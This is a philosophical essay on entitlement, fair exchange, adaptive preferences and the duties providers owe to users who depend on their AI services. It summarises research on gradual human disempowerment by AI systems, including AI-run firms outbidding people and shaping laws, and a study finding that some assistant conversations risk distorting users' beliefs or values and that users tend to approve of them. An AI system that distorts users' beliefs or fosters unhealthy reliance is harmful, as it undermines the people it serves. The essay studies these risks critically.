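Nozick accepted that murder, plunder, enslavement and fraud lie behind much existing property, so his argument doesn't justify any actual fortune until someone has corrected the relevant wrongs. He suggested that a rough correction might involve taxing groups that had probably gained from past injustice and paying groups that had probably lost. Small risks of fraud also add up over a long series of transfers. If each of a thousand transfers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of involving an undetected fraud, the chance that none does is only about 37%.

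John Rawls, the best-known defender of the kind of theory Nozick attacked, questioned what people own at the start. He held that principles of justice apply to a society's basic rules, including its taxes, and that people are entitled to what they earn under those rules. Chamberlain played knowing that he would owe tax, so on this view a 70% tax would take nothing he had a right to keep.

Defenders of Nozick reply that an economy changes in ways nobody foresees, so a government that wants to maintain a pattern must keep changing the rules, and people never know what is really theirs. Gordon Barnes answered that they don't know this in a free market either, because nobody can predict what their skills or property will be worth. Rodgers and Rodgers think this misses the point, since under Nozick's theory people are sure to keep their things, whatever those things are worth. That difference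 is real, but secure ownership may not protect people much. The clinic, for instance, still owns everything it owned three years ago, but it pays 100 a year more for the same service.

### The transfers

G. A. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the pin still belongs to its first owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a just transfer needs more than the absence of wrongdoing, probably an informed and voluntary choice by both sides. It adds that Nozick never set out what makes a transfer just, so his readers have to decide how much each side must know.

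Cohen's main objection is that fans can want to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play without wanting him to have the money. The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) explains that Cohen thought we should limit what one person holds, however he came by it, if it would give him unacceptable power over others. The fans may not have considered that Chamberlain could gain such power, or may dislike it.

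This objection isn't very strong against each individual payment, because shoppers rarely know or approve of what a shopkeeper will do with their money, and their purchases are still valid. It is stronger against the claim that a million valid payments must have a just result.

Barnes and Serena Olsaretti disagreed about deals that people are forced into by need rather than by a threat. These deals aren't voluntary by Olsaretti's definition, so if justice is preserved only by voluntary transfers, it isn't preserved by a history that includes such deals. Barnes used his example of the desert guide to argue that coercion makes a deal unjust but need alone doesn't.

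In reply, Olsaretti suggested limiting her objection to deals that the other side intentionally helps to force. On this version, the clinic's first contract is harmless, but the renewal might not be if the clinic couldn't find 300 and the provider chose its price with that in mind.

Bornschein argues that even a libertarian who accepts Olsaretti's definition needn't support a safety net, because taxing people interferes with them and letting someone starve does not. He adds that an employee who may quit at any time has no binding obligation to work, so her job doesn't disrupt justice even if she took it non-voluntarily. This may settle whether anyone can make her stay in the job, but Nozick's argument is about what people are entitled to hold. Bornschein's point leaves open whether her employer is entitled to what he gained from the work she has already done.

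### The sum of the steps

Nozick thought that Chamberlain's deal left everyone else's share unchanged. Cohen answered that what people can do with their shares depends partly on what others have. The deal may even go against the interests of people not yet born. Suppose a second clinic never buys the AI service and keeps its own records for 100 a year. As other clinics lay off their staff, the local college stops training record keepers, and the second clinic's costs rise to 150, even though it still has all its property and never agreed to any of the deals.

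People who agreed to one of the deals may also object to the combined result. A fan who values equality could stay at home, but Chamberlain would still get $249,999.75 and she would miss the game. She might gladly give up basketball if she knew that enough others would too. Without that assurance she pays, and so does everyone who thinks as she does. Paying her quarter is therefore poor evidence that she accepts the outcome. Cohen's solution was a tax, approved by democratic vote, that keeps differences in wealth within limits. Fans could then buy tickets without worrying about the combined effect of all the purchases.

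In 2016 Barnes, who had defended forced deals against Olsaretti, made a related objection to the Chamberlain argument. One season like Chamberlain's does little harm, but many similar deals over the years could produce extreme inequality, which might harm people in other ways. The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack had already asked why anyone should expect the side effects of such wealth to be bad on balance. Barnes replied that this was a question of fact and that Mack had given no evidence.

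Rodgers and Rodgers answer that Nozick and Mack both limit what people may do with their property when the effects on others are bad enough, and that both cite economic work suggesting that markets rarely reach those limits. Rodgers and Rodgers don't claim to settle the factual question. But by defending the view this way, they concede that the justice of each step isn't quite enough to make the outcome legitimate, so the dispute is now about how bad the result has to be before the limits apply.

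### The only water hole

Nozick took his limit from John Locke, who held that people who take unowned things must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under Nozick's version, known as the Lockean proviso, taking something doesn't create a permanent right to it if people who can no longer use it are left worse off, unless the owner compensates them.

Under the Lockean proviso in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. Neither may an owner whose water hole is the last one left because all the others happened to dry up, though Nozick thought the case would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to keep his from drying up. And since nobody may take all the drinkable water, nobody may buy it all from willing sellers either, even if each purchase would be innocent on its own.

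He thought this would almost never happen, because the more of a scarce thing someone buys, the more the rest will cost. He allowed for exceptions, such as a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners at once, but he believed that a free market would not violate the proviso.

On Nozick's theory, the sole supplier of an essential AI service is closer to his medical researcher, who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals, than to the owner of the water hole. The researcher may refuse to sell except on his own terms, because patients could get the same chemicals and are no worse off than if he had made nothing. Someone else may even buy his whole supply. The clinic's provider likewise built its service from things that others could buy. It also drew away the clinic's staff by being useful, but Nozick does not count losses caused by competition.

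The proviso's baseline is also very low. On the encyclopedia's reading, it is roughly how well people would live if nobody had ever taken natural resources into private ownership. A clinic that pays 170, or even 299, is far above that baseline.

The proviso could apply if the provider bought up something scarce that every rival needs, such as all the electricity in a region. Nozick's remarks on patents suggest another limit. A patent stops other people from using what they might have invented themselves, so he thought it should last about as long as they would have taken to invent it. If the provider held a patent on the only workable method, the patent should likewise expire after about that long. But this wouldn't help a clinic whose provider has no patent and is simply ahead of its rivals.

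Nozick's confidence in markets also seems less secure for software than for water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) notes that network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, lead to highly concentrated digital markets. Growth then makes further growth easier, whereas buying up water gets harder the more one buys. Nozick himself used a similar argument to explain why one protection agency would come to dominate a territory, since disputes are easier to resolve among clients of the same agency. He denied that the argument applied to other businesses, on the grounds that protection agencies use force, but the advantage of having more clients doesn't depend on force.

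### A fair game with one winner

Fair trades can concentrate wealth even without network effects. Physicists who study inequality use the yard-sale model of exchange, which, according to *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020), Chakraborti proposed in 2002. It is named after the informal sales where people may pay slightly too much or too little. In the model, two traders meet, a fair coin decides who gains, and the amount at stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer trader's wealth.

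Suppose two traders have 100 each, the fraction is 20%, and they take turns winning.

| Round | Stake | Winner | Ann has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | Ann | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | Ben | 104 | 96 |
| 3 | 19.20 | Ann | 123.20 | 76.80 |
| 4 | 15.36 | Ben | 107.84 | 92.16 |

Ann and Ben have each won twice, but Ben is behind. A loss multiplies his wealth by 0.8 and a win by 1.2, so one loss and one win leave him with 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of what he had. After a hundred rounds, with fifty wins each, he would have about 13 and Ann about 187. If the stake had always been 20, one win each would have brought them back to 100.

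If Ben has wealth w, he can expect to have ½(1.2w) + ½(0.8w) = w after the next toss, so no single toss is unfair. *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014) points out that neither rich nor poor traders have a strategic reason to refuse such trades. But *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that the stakes shrink as one trader gets poorer, so recovering lost wealth becomes hard. With many traders, nearly all the wealth eventually goes to one of them.

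Ben's expected wealth never changes, so we can calculate his chance of ending up with nearly everything. If he has 80 of the 200, that chance p must satisfy 200p = 80, which makes it 40%. Among a thousand traders who start with equal wealth, each has one chance in a thousand. Together, the small trades amount to a lottery for everyone's wealth that nobody agreed to enter.

The model shows that extreme concentration doesn't require fraud, skill or even an advantage for the rich. It can't show that the result is unjust. A follower of Nozick could accept the final distribution along with every toss, but couldn't defend it on the grounds that the winner must have served people better than anyone else.

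Real deals usually benefit both sides, but in the basic model one trader gains only what the other loses. If both traders' wealth also grew by 3% each round, Ben's wealth would typically rise by nearly 1% a round once he was well behind, but his share of the total would keep shrinking. The basic model also leaves out people's ability to save, borrow, choose their partners or stop trading. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) lists versions that add production, debt, taxes and other features. It also reports a proof by Börgers and Greengard that when people trade only with neighbours in a network, wealth in many such models gathers locally, and two wealthy traders can't be neighbours.

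Redistribution changes the result most. In one extension, everyone pays a fixed share of their wealth and gets back an equal share of the total, while the richer trader has better odds in each toss. Wealth then concentrates in one holder only if that advantage outweighs the redistribution. The result also depends on the form of the advantage. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) describes a version in which the advantage grows smoothly with the wealth gap, and one oligarch holds only part of the wealth. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015) concludes that the model will probably need many improvements before anyone uses it to study public policy.

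### Handing things over to AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without the sudden seizure of power that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve. Firms, governments and individuals would each have good reason to let AI do more, and the resulting series of handovers would involve influence as well as wealth.

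Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies and states serve people. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on taxes from wages has reason to keep its citizens educated and fairly content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI could do all this work better and for less, that need would disappear. They draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

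Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that relied on human soldiers might fall behind its enemies. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would help bring the change about. Opting out would become harder as more of social life went through AI systems, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

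They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through dividends or state payments, but have less and less say over how the economy runs. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the risk of the second outcome, with AI displacing people from paid work until they can't afford to survive.

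The weakest part of the argument is the inference that people who are no longer needed will no longer be served. Many governments pay pensions to people who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote and that younger workers expect to retire. That is plausible, but then the habits and laws that protect pensioners might also protect everyone else for some time.

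Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as determining what society becomes. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the decline worse, and leave out organised opposition and social conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people may decline to walk through. He also expects people to react to what they think is coming, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. As a result, the worst upheaval might come before the most advanced AI.

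The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that whoever resisted would lose out to those who didn't. This explains why resistance is difficult but doesn't show that it would always fail. Jedlička aims to widen the range of possible futures and doesn't show that opposition would succeed. His own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which could make a bad course harder to leave.

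### Who agreed to what

Many of these handovers would satisfy the people who make them. Most would also affect others.

| Handover | Who agrees | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A firm gives its bookkeeping to an AI system | The firm and the provider | Its bookkeepers, and students training for such jobs |
| Someone turns to an AI companion for company | The user and the provider | Friends who see less of her |
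| AI-run businesses buy up land and energy | Buyers and sellers | Everyone who then pays more for them |
| A government automates its police | Officials, and perhaps most voters | Outvoted citizens, children and later generations |
| Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Perhaps lawmakers, perhaps nobody if wages simply shrink | Citizens whose work the government no longer needs |

Nozick would see no injustice in the first two rows, because the bookkeepers had no right to continued employment and friends have no right to someone's company. The third row could violate his proviso if it left people worse off than they would be without private property, but that would hardly happen before they were destitute. Mack's limit might apply sooner. He held that people may not use their property in ways that severely nullify others' ability to use their talents to act on the world. If AI-run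 businesses held so much land and energy that others had nothing left to work with, their combined holdings would seem to cross that limit even if each firm had bought its share innocently.

The last two rows concern political influence, whereas Nozick's principle is about property. A citizen can keep everything she owns and still lose her say in how the police treat her. Nozick's minimal state works more like a company with clients and, according to the encyclopedia, has no elections, so his theory gives little guidance about losing the influence that a vote provides.

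Cohen's tax might be a remedy, since voters could approve limits on the total that nobody can set in a single contract. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may shift the problem elsewhere. If most people lived on payments from AI profits, they would depend on the government for their income, and the government would depend less on their work and taxes. Voters would be in a much stronger position to set those limits, and to make them hard to repeal, while the government still needed both.

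## Preferences formed after options have narrowed

Voters who still have the power to limit AI may not want to do so. People who have relied on a service for years can lose the wish to live without it. Someone may be happy with her situation partly because her alternatives have gone, so she may have grounds for complaint even though she is happy. A preference shaped by the lack of better options is called an adaptive preference.

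### The fox and the grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster took the idea from a fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, he used the fable to argue against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Their view implies that the fox loses nothing if we keep the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. If people's wants always adjusted to whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them equally and utilitarians could not choose between policies.

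People also stop wanting things because they learn more about them or deliberately change their own tastes. A fox who tastes the grapes and finds them sour would leave them alone even if someone lowered the vine, whereas Elster's fox might want them again. A woman who can't afford to travel may take up gardening and teach herself to enjoy staying at home. Elster called this character planning and didn't think it threatened her autonomy.

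Others accept a bad deal without changing their preferences. The clinic's managers agreed to pay 170 but would still rather have their old staff back for 100. The philosopher Serene Khader calls it "psychologizing the structural" to mistake such a choice for a real preference. A choice shows only how someone ranks the options she has, according to a review of Khader's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a woman who marries a financially stable man because she can't otherwise feed her daughter, and argues that forced trade-offs like hers aren't adaptive preferences.

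Adaptation is harder to distinguish from character planning, since both fit a person's wants to her options. Elster stressed that the fox's change of mind happens without his being aware of it. But most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for sleep, and nobody thinks that makes them suspect. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) suggests that an adaptive preference has a covert explanation, one that holds only as long as the person is unaware of it. The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that his only reason was that he couldn't reach them, whereas the gardener knows why she took up gardening and still enjoys it. Colburn thinks covert influences undermine autonomy because a person under them isn't deciding for herself what is valuable.

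### Satisfaction as a measure of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desires. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still be happy if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

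Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities that every society should secure. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) admits that many women have not wanted some of these capabilities for themselves, but replies that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

It isn't clear how common adaptation is. Tania Burchardt studied British sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed. That fits the theory, although some may have left because they needed a wage. LibreTexts also cites David Clark, who reviewed the evidence from poor countries and thought it gave the theory only limited support.

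### Four tests and one adviser

Ines used to make her own decisions about money, work and family, often after talking to her sister. For three years she has taken these questions to an AI adviser instead. She is now out of practice at deciding, and she and her sister rarely speak. She was once proud of making up her own mind, but now she calls that overrated and wouldn't give up the adviser even if someone offered to help her manage without it. The advice has been good, and she has a job, a home and her health.

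Philosophers disagree about what would make her preference defective.

| | What makes a preference defective | What matters about Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | It formed behind her back because an option had gone | Why she stopped valuing her own judgment |
| Nussbaum | She doesn't want a central capability, because of injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit | Whether she still cares about being able to decide for herself |
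| Khader | It conflicts with her basic flourishing and formed in bad conditions | How well her life is going, and how it was going when she began |
| Donald Bruckner | She wouldn't endorse it on reflection | What she would say after thinking it over |

On Elster's test, whether Ines's preference is adaptive depends on what caused it. It is adaptive if she sensed that she could no longer cope alone and dismissed self-reliance to spare herself the discomfort. If she instead compared her own decisions with the adviser's and found the adviser's better, her preference is the result of learning. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, and on Colburn's account she can't tell either while the influence lasts.

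Telling her may help, however. Colburn borrows a case in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film to make the audience want some. Once people know, they either reject the craving or find their own reasons to want ice cream. Ines might likewise admit that she misses deciding for herself, or point to the money the adviser has saved her.

Nussbaum wants people to have capabilities but doesn't insist that they use them. She could accept that Ines takes advice on everything, provided Ines could still decide without it. But it would worry her that Ines no longer minds losing that ability, especially if Ines came to feel this way out of habit.

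Khader wrote mainly about poor and oppressed women, and she rejects Elster's view that their preferences are irrational or unconscious. She defines an adaptive preference as one that conflicts with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that didn't favour flourishing, and might change if the person examined it and lived in better conditions. Ines is doing well, so her preference doesn't count as adaptive. It might count if she had turned to the adviser because she was isolated and could get no other help, and had since stopped looking after herself.

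Bruckner thinks many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, since people's wants normally respond to what is available to them. Ines would probably endorse hers. He grants that it is hard to say what kind of reflection should count. People can endorse inconsistent preferences after thinking about them, but requiring full information about every alternative would ask too much. Ines's case is harder still because she would probably think the question over with the adviser. If she thought it over alone, she would be relying on a skill she has neglected for three years.

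The tests disagree partly because they serve different purposes. Elster and Colburn want to know whether a preference is really the person's own, while Khader wants to know when public institutions should try to help her change it. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it isn't because they are adaptive. That seems right about Ines's welfare, since bad advice would hurt her however she came to want it. But the history of her preference affects how much we can infer from her satisfaction.

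### Valid consent and weak evidence

Suppose the adviser's price triples and Ines gladly renews. She is competent, she knows the price and nobody has threatened her. She renews because she likes the service, so her choice, like Wendy's in the fenced city, also seems voluntary by Olsaretti's definition. By that definition, it would not matter whether the fence had caused Wendy's contentment.

Wertheimer's point about desperate people also counts against treating consent as invalid because it rests on an adaptive preference. A woman who grew up with few options would be even worse off if she couldn't validly agree to a job, a marriage or an operation that suited her adapted tastes. But if the provider covertly produced the preference, as the cinema did, there is a good case that the provider can't rely on her consent. The reason is what the provider did to her, and it would apply even if she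 had had plenty of options.

A more modest claim is that her consent is valid but is weak evidence that the deal is good for her. We usually take a customer's satisfaction as a sign that she has benefited. How strong a sign it is depends on how often people would be satisfied with a bad deal:

odds that the deal is good, given satisfaction = prior odds × P(satisfied | good) / P(satisfied | bad)

Suppose that good and bad deals are equally common, and that 90% of people with a good deal are satisfied. If only 30% of people with a bad deal are satisfied, a satisfied customer has a 75% chance of having a good one. If adaptation raises the 30% to 80%, her chance falls to about 53%, so her satisfaction tells us almost nothing. These figures are invented, but whenever people adapt to bad deals, satisfaction becomes weaker evidence that a deal is good. Ines's deal may still be good, but we need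 other evidence to tell, such as how her decisions have turned out.

Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) makes a much stronger claim. He imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests and makes their decisions better than they could, and argues that no reward could compensate them for the autonomy they would lose. He compares them to the "happy slaves" whom American slave owners described in defence of slavery. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But Douglass meant that observers had mistaken misery for happiness, which is a different error from trusting a happiness that is real but adapted. Krook also holds that people deprived of freedom can't be truly happy. His argument doesn't need this claim, since slavery would be wrong even if some slaves were content. The comparison is also too strong for Ines, who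 can cancel her subscription, although she would find it hard to manage without it.

### The charge of paternalism

It may seem insulting to tell Ines that her satisfaction proves little. She is an adult, and people who criticise her preference may just dislike the way she lives. Khader warns against "confusing difference with deprivation", that is, failing to see that an unfamiliar way of life can be good.

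The charge is strongest against someone who treats Ines's consent as invalid, because that person would take the decision away from her. Someone who only doubts what her satisfaction proves can still respect her choice. He can keep other options open for her or ask whether she would like practice at deciding alone, and she can refuse. Khader replies similarly that institutions should work out with people what would make their lives go better, starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing. She admits that this is difficult when someone really doesn't want to flourish.

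The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Khader is too anxious to avoid questioning people's autonomy. Khader rejects the idea that adaptive preferences lack autonomy, partly on the grounds that it would encourage disrespectful policies, such as urging people to abandon their values. As the reviewer points out, the idea could be true even if people would misuse it. Ines's preference may not be fully her own, and it may still be wrong to interfere with it.

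### What users' conversations show

Until recently there was little evidence about how many people rely on AI as heavily as Ines does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest. Over 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one step of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-step scale.

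The researchers treated reliance as making these distortions more likely, not as a distortion in itself. They noted that losing a skill can be harmless, as when someone with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Reliance | What the conversation suggests | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user has other resources and copes normally without AI | Nearly all |
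| Mild | She checks with it habitually or feels uneasy without it, but still copes | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | She has difficulty functioning without it and takes many problems to it | About 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | She can't function without it | About 1 in 2,500 |

Users showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude in 3,850 conversations. In most of these, the user had some support from other people, but in about a quarter that support was absent, estranged or rejected. The more a user relied on Claude, the more likely the conversation was to carry a risk of distortion.

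Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written, but it stayed high among users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

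These findings suggest that some people depend on AI in the sense used here, meaning that they need it and have few other places to turn. The findings don't show how many people do. The researchers counted conversations without tracking users across them, so a few heavy users could account for many of the severe cases. Someone who depends on Claude but never mentions it wouldn't be counted. The sample also covers only one company's product.

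The findings also don't show that anyone's preferences have changed. To show that, we would need to know what users wanted before they began and why they stopped wanting it. Some of the most dependent users kept returning compulsively although they said they intended to act independently, so unlike the fox, they still wanted what they couldn't reach. A fully adapted user might show no distress and talk about Claude as cheerfully as Ines does about her adviser, so a grade based on signs of distress could easily miss her. The high ratings don't show a change either, because people may have liked being agreed with all along.

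Studies that follow people over time could better show whether their wishes have adapted to the options they have. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one by Hannah Kirk and colleagues and the other by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, and report that neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Those findings don't show whether the participants' wishes had adapted. To find out, researchers could ask people at the start how much they want to be able to manage alone, and ask again after a year of use. They could then give some of them a practical way to do without the AI, such as training or a human adviser. If those people began to want independence again, their earlier contentment probably came from lacking an alternative rather than from learning that they were better off relying on AI.

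## What is owed to people who depend on you

Suppose the firm that runs Ines's adviser plans to shut it down next week. The contract allows this, and nobody promised her the service would last. But she is out of practice at making decisions and rarely speaks to her sister, so she will find it hard to cope. If the firm owes her anything, such as a few months' warning, the duty can't come from a promise.

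### Duties that nobody agreed to

Philosophers call a duty special if we owe it to particular people, such as our children or clients, and not to everyone. On one view, which its critics call voluntarism, people have special duties only if they chose to take them on. Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argues instead that special duties arise because some people are particularly vulnerable to our choices, and that we owe more to people the more they depend on us.

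Parents must feed their baby even though it can't make a contract with them, and even if they never planned to have a child. Goodin uses vulnerability to explain even promises. According to *Promises and Contracts*, a post on a blog about his ideas, he thought a promise matters mainly because the other person builds her plans around it. But this can't explain every promise, since a woman who promises her dying father to look after his garden still seems bound after his death, when he no longer has any plans.

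Goodin adds that the duty falls on those with a special ability to help, since vulnerability alone doesn't settle who has to. *The Vulnerability Principle*, from the same blog, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. A nurse on board has a stronger duty to try to revive him than a philosopher who never learned how.

He thought a dependency is open to exploitation when four conditions hold: power is unequal, the weaker party needs what the relationship provides to protect vital interests, she can't get it elsewhere, and the stronger party controls the supply at its discretion. If any condition is missing, the dependency may be acceptable. A patient under anaesthetic is helpless, but the law and professional rules leave her surgeon little discretion. The clinic's case is less clear. Its provider has more power and, once the contract ends, full discretion, but in practice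 the clinic lacks an alternative only if it can't find the 300.

Suppose the contract has ended and the provider never promised to renew it. A voluntarist would say the provider may leave tomorrow. That seems too lenient if its sales staff had assured the clinic that it could safely lay off its own staff. Goodin's view gives the clinic more protection. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes his claim that duties to dependent people "precede and constrain any bargain", so the provider couldn't escape them with a clause letting it leave at will.

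But his principle also seems to impose duties on too many people. A rival firm that could serve the clinic just as cheaply is equally able to help, though it has never dealt with the clinic. Reliance isn't always enough to create a duty either. If a man walks past the same houses at eight every morning and the neighbours set their clocks by him, he needn't warn them before he goes on holiday. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* suggests a mixed account, in which vulnerability explains part of a special duty and something else explains why a particular person bears it. The provider, unlike the walker and the rival firm, invited the clinic's reliance and profited from it.

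### Vulnerability that a relationship creates

The legal theorist Martha Fineman treats vulnerability as universal, because our bodies can fail and we all depend on others at times. Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish three sources of vulnerability, which *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty or bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from a response meant to help, as when a system designed to relieve loneliness drives away a person's friends. Ines's adviser may have done something similar by giving her good advice until she could no longer manage without it.

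The vulnerability that everyone shares is a good argument for hospitals and pensions, but it doesn't identify which provider must help a particular person. When a relationship has made someone vulnerable, the duty falls on the other party to that relationship. A doctor who prescribes a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly must help her patient come off it or find another doctor, even if she never promised to go on treating him. A different doctor who meets the same patient by chance on a train owes him at most emergency help.

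A provider can have this kind of responsibility without having done anything wrong. If one clinic's record keepers retired and another's left because the provider's service had taken over their work, the provider has a reason to help the second clinic that doesn't apply to the first, even if it wronged neither. That reason is weaker if the second clinic's managers foresaw the dependence and chose it.

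Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, makes a related argument about AI companions. Someone whose friend turns cold can ask her why. If a companion turns cold after an update, the firm that made the change isn't part of the conversation, and the companion can't answer for it. Lange thinks that, unless other considerations justify it, it is wrong to design a product that invites the commitment people give to friends while the firm keeps the power to change it in this way. The argument applies to Ines if the adviser's design encouraged her to treat it as a confidant, but not to the clinic, which always knew it was dealing with a supplier.

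### Three duties and the fear of deterring help

A provider that has caused reliance might have duties not to exploit it, not to withdraw abruptly, and to reduce it. The first duty concerns the price and other terms, and it applies no matter who caused the reliance. For example, the tug master asked too much even though he had not endangered the ship.

The duty not to withdraw abruptly can place little burden on the provider. Suppose the clinic could hire and train new staff within a year. If the provider gave a year's notice and kept charging 170 until then, both sides would still gain from the deal. Keeping a whole service open for its last few customers would be a much heavier burden.

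Reducing the dependence costs the provider more. The provider could make the clinic's records easy to move and help the clinic keep two people trained. If that cut the clinic's cost of doing without the provider from 300 to 200, the price that splits the surplus evenly would fall from 170 to 120. The duty can also be hard to carry out. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how AI companionships end, warns that guiding users back towards other people assumes they have someone to go to. Ines might also not want the help.

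All three duties could discourage people from offering help. A man thinking of driving his neighbour to dialysis every Tuesday might never offer if one lift obliged him to continue for years, and she would be worse off. Firms might likewise turn away the customers most likely to become dependent.

This objection is strong against a duty to continue indefinitely, but weak against a duty to give notice. The driver can say at the start that he is free only until June, and few people would refuse to give lifts because they might have to give two weeks' notice. A firm can also include the cost of notice in its initial price. The objection is stronger against the duty to reduce dependence, especially when the service is free and customers don't help pay for that work. A fair compromise would be to ask more of providers that encouraged the reliance and made money from it.

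### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period (Willison 2025). Users protested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again by default, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

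*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the protest's hashtag on X over nine days. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One person who had used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, many of them run by people upset enough to protest, so they can't show how common such dependence was.

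If OpenAI had made no promise to keep GPT-4o, a voluntarist would say that it owed these users no notice in August. Goodin could say that it owed them notice anyway, because they had built their work around the model and OpenAI could keep it running, as it soon showed. After Altman's promise, OpenAI owed them notice on both views.

Free users had to subscribe to get GPT-4o back, and Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* compares this to a dealer's trick. The charge of exploitation looks weak, because OpenAI charged dependent users no more than other subscribers. The cheapest plan with GPT-4o cost $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said OpenAI removed the model to make the product simpler. But people who had relied on free access still had reason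 to complain about the lack of warning.

OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice of the second withdrawal, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI 2026). Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT.

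Fifteen days' notice may be enough for someone who needs to rewrite a few prompts, but not for someone who has confided in the model every night for a year. OpenAI pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure matters to the cost per user of keeping the model, but it doesn't measure how much those users depended on it. OpenAI had also given its newer models warmer styles in response to users' complaints, which made the move easier but left people just as dependent on OpenAI.

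### A provider that was not free to continue

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

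| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision | OpenAI | OpenAI | The US government for foreign nationals, Anthropic for everyone else |
| Notice to users | None | 15 days | None |
| Time since the model's release | About 15 months | About 21 months | 3 days |
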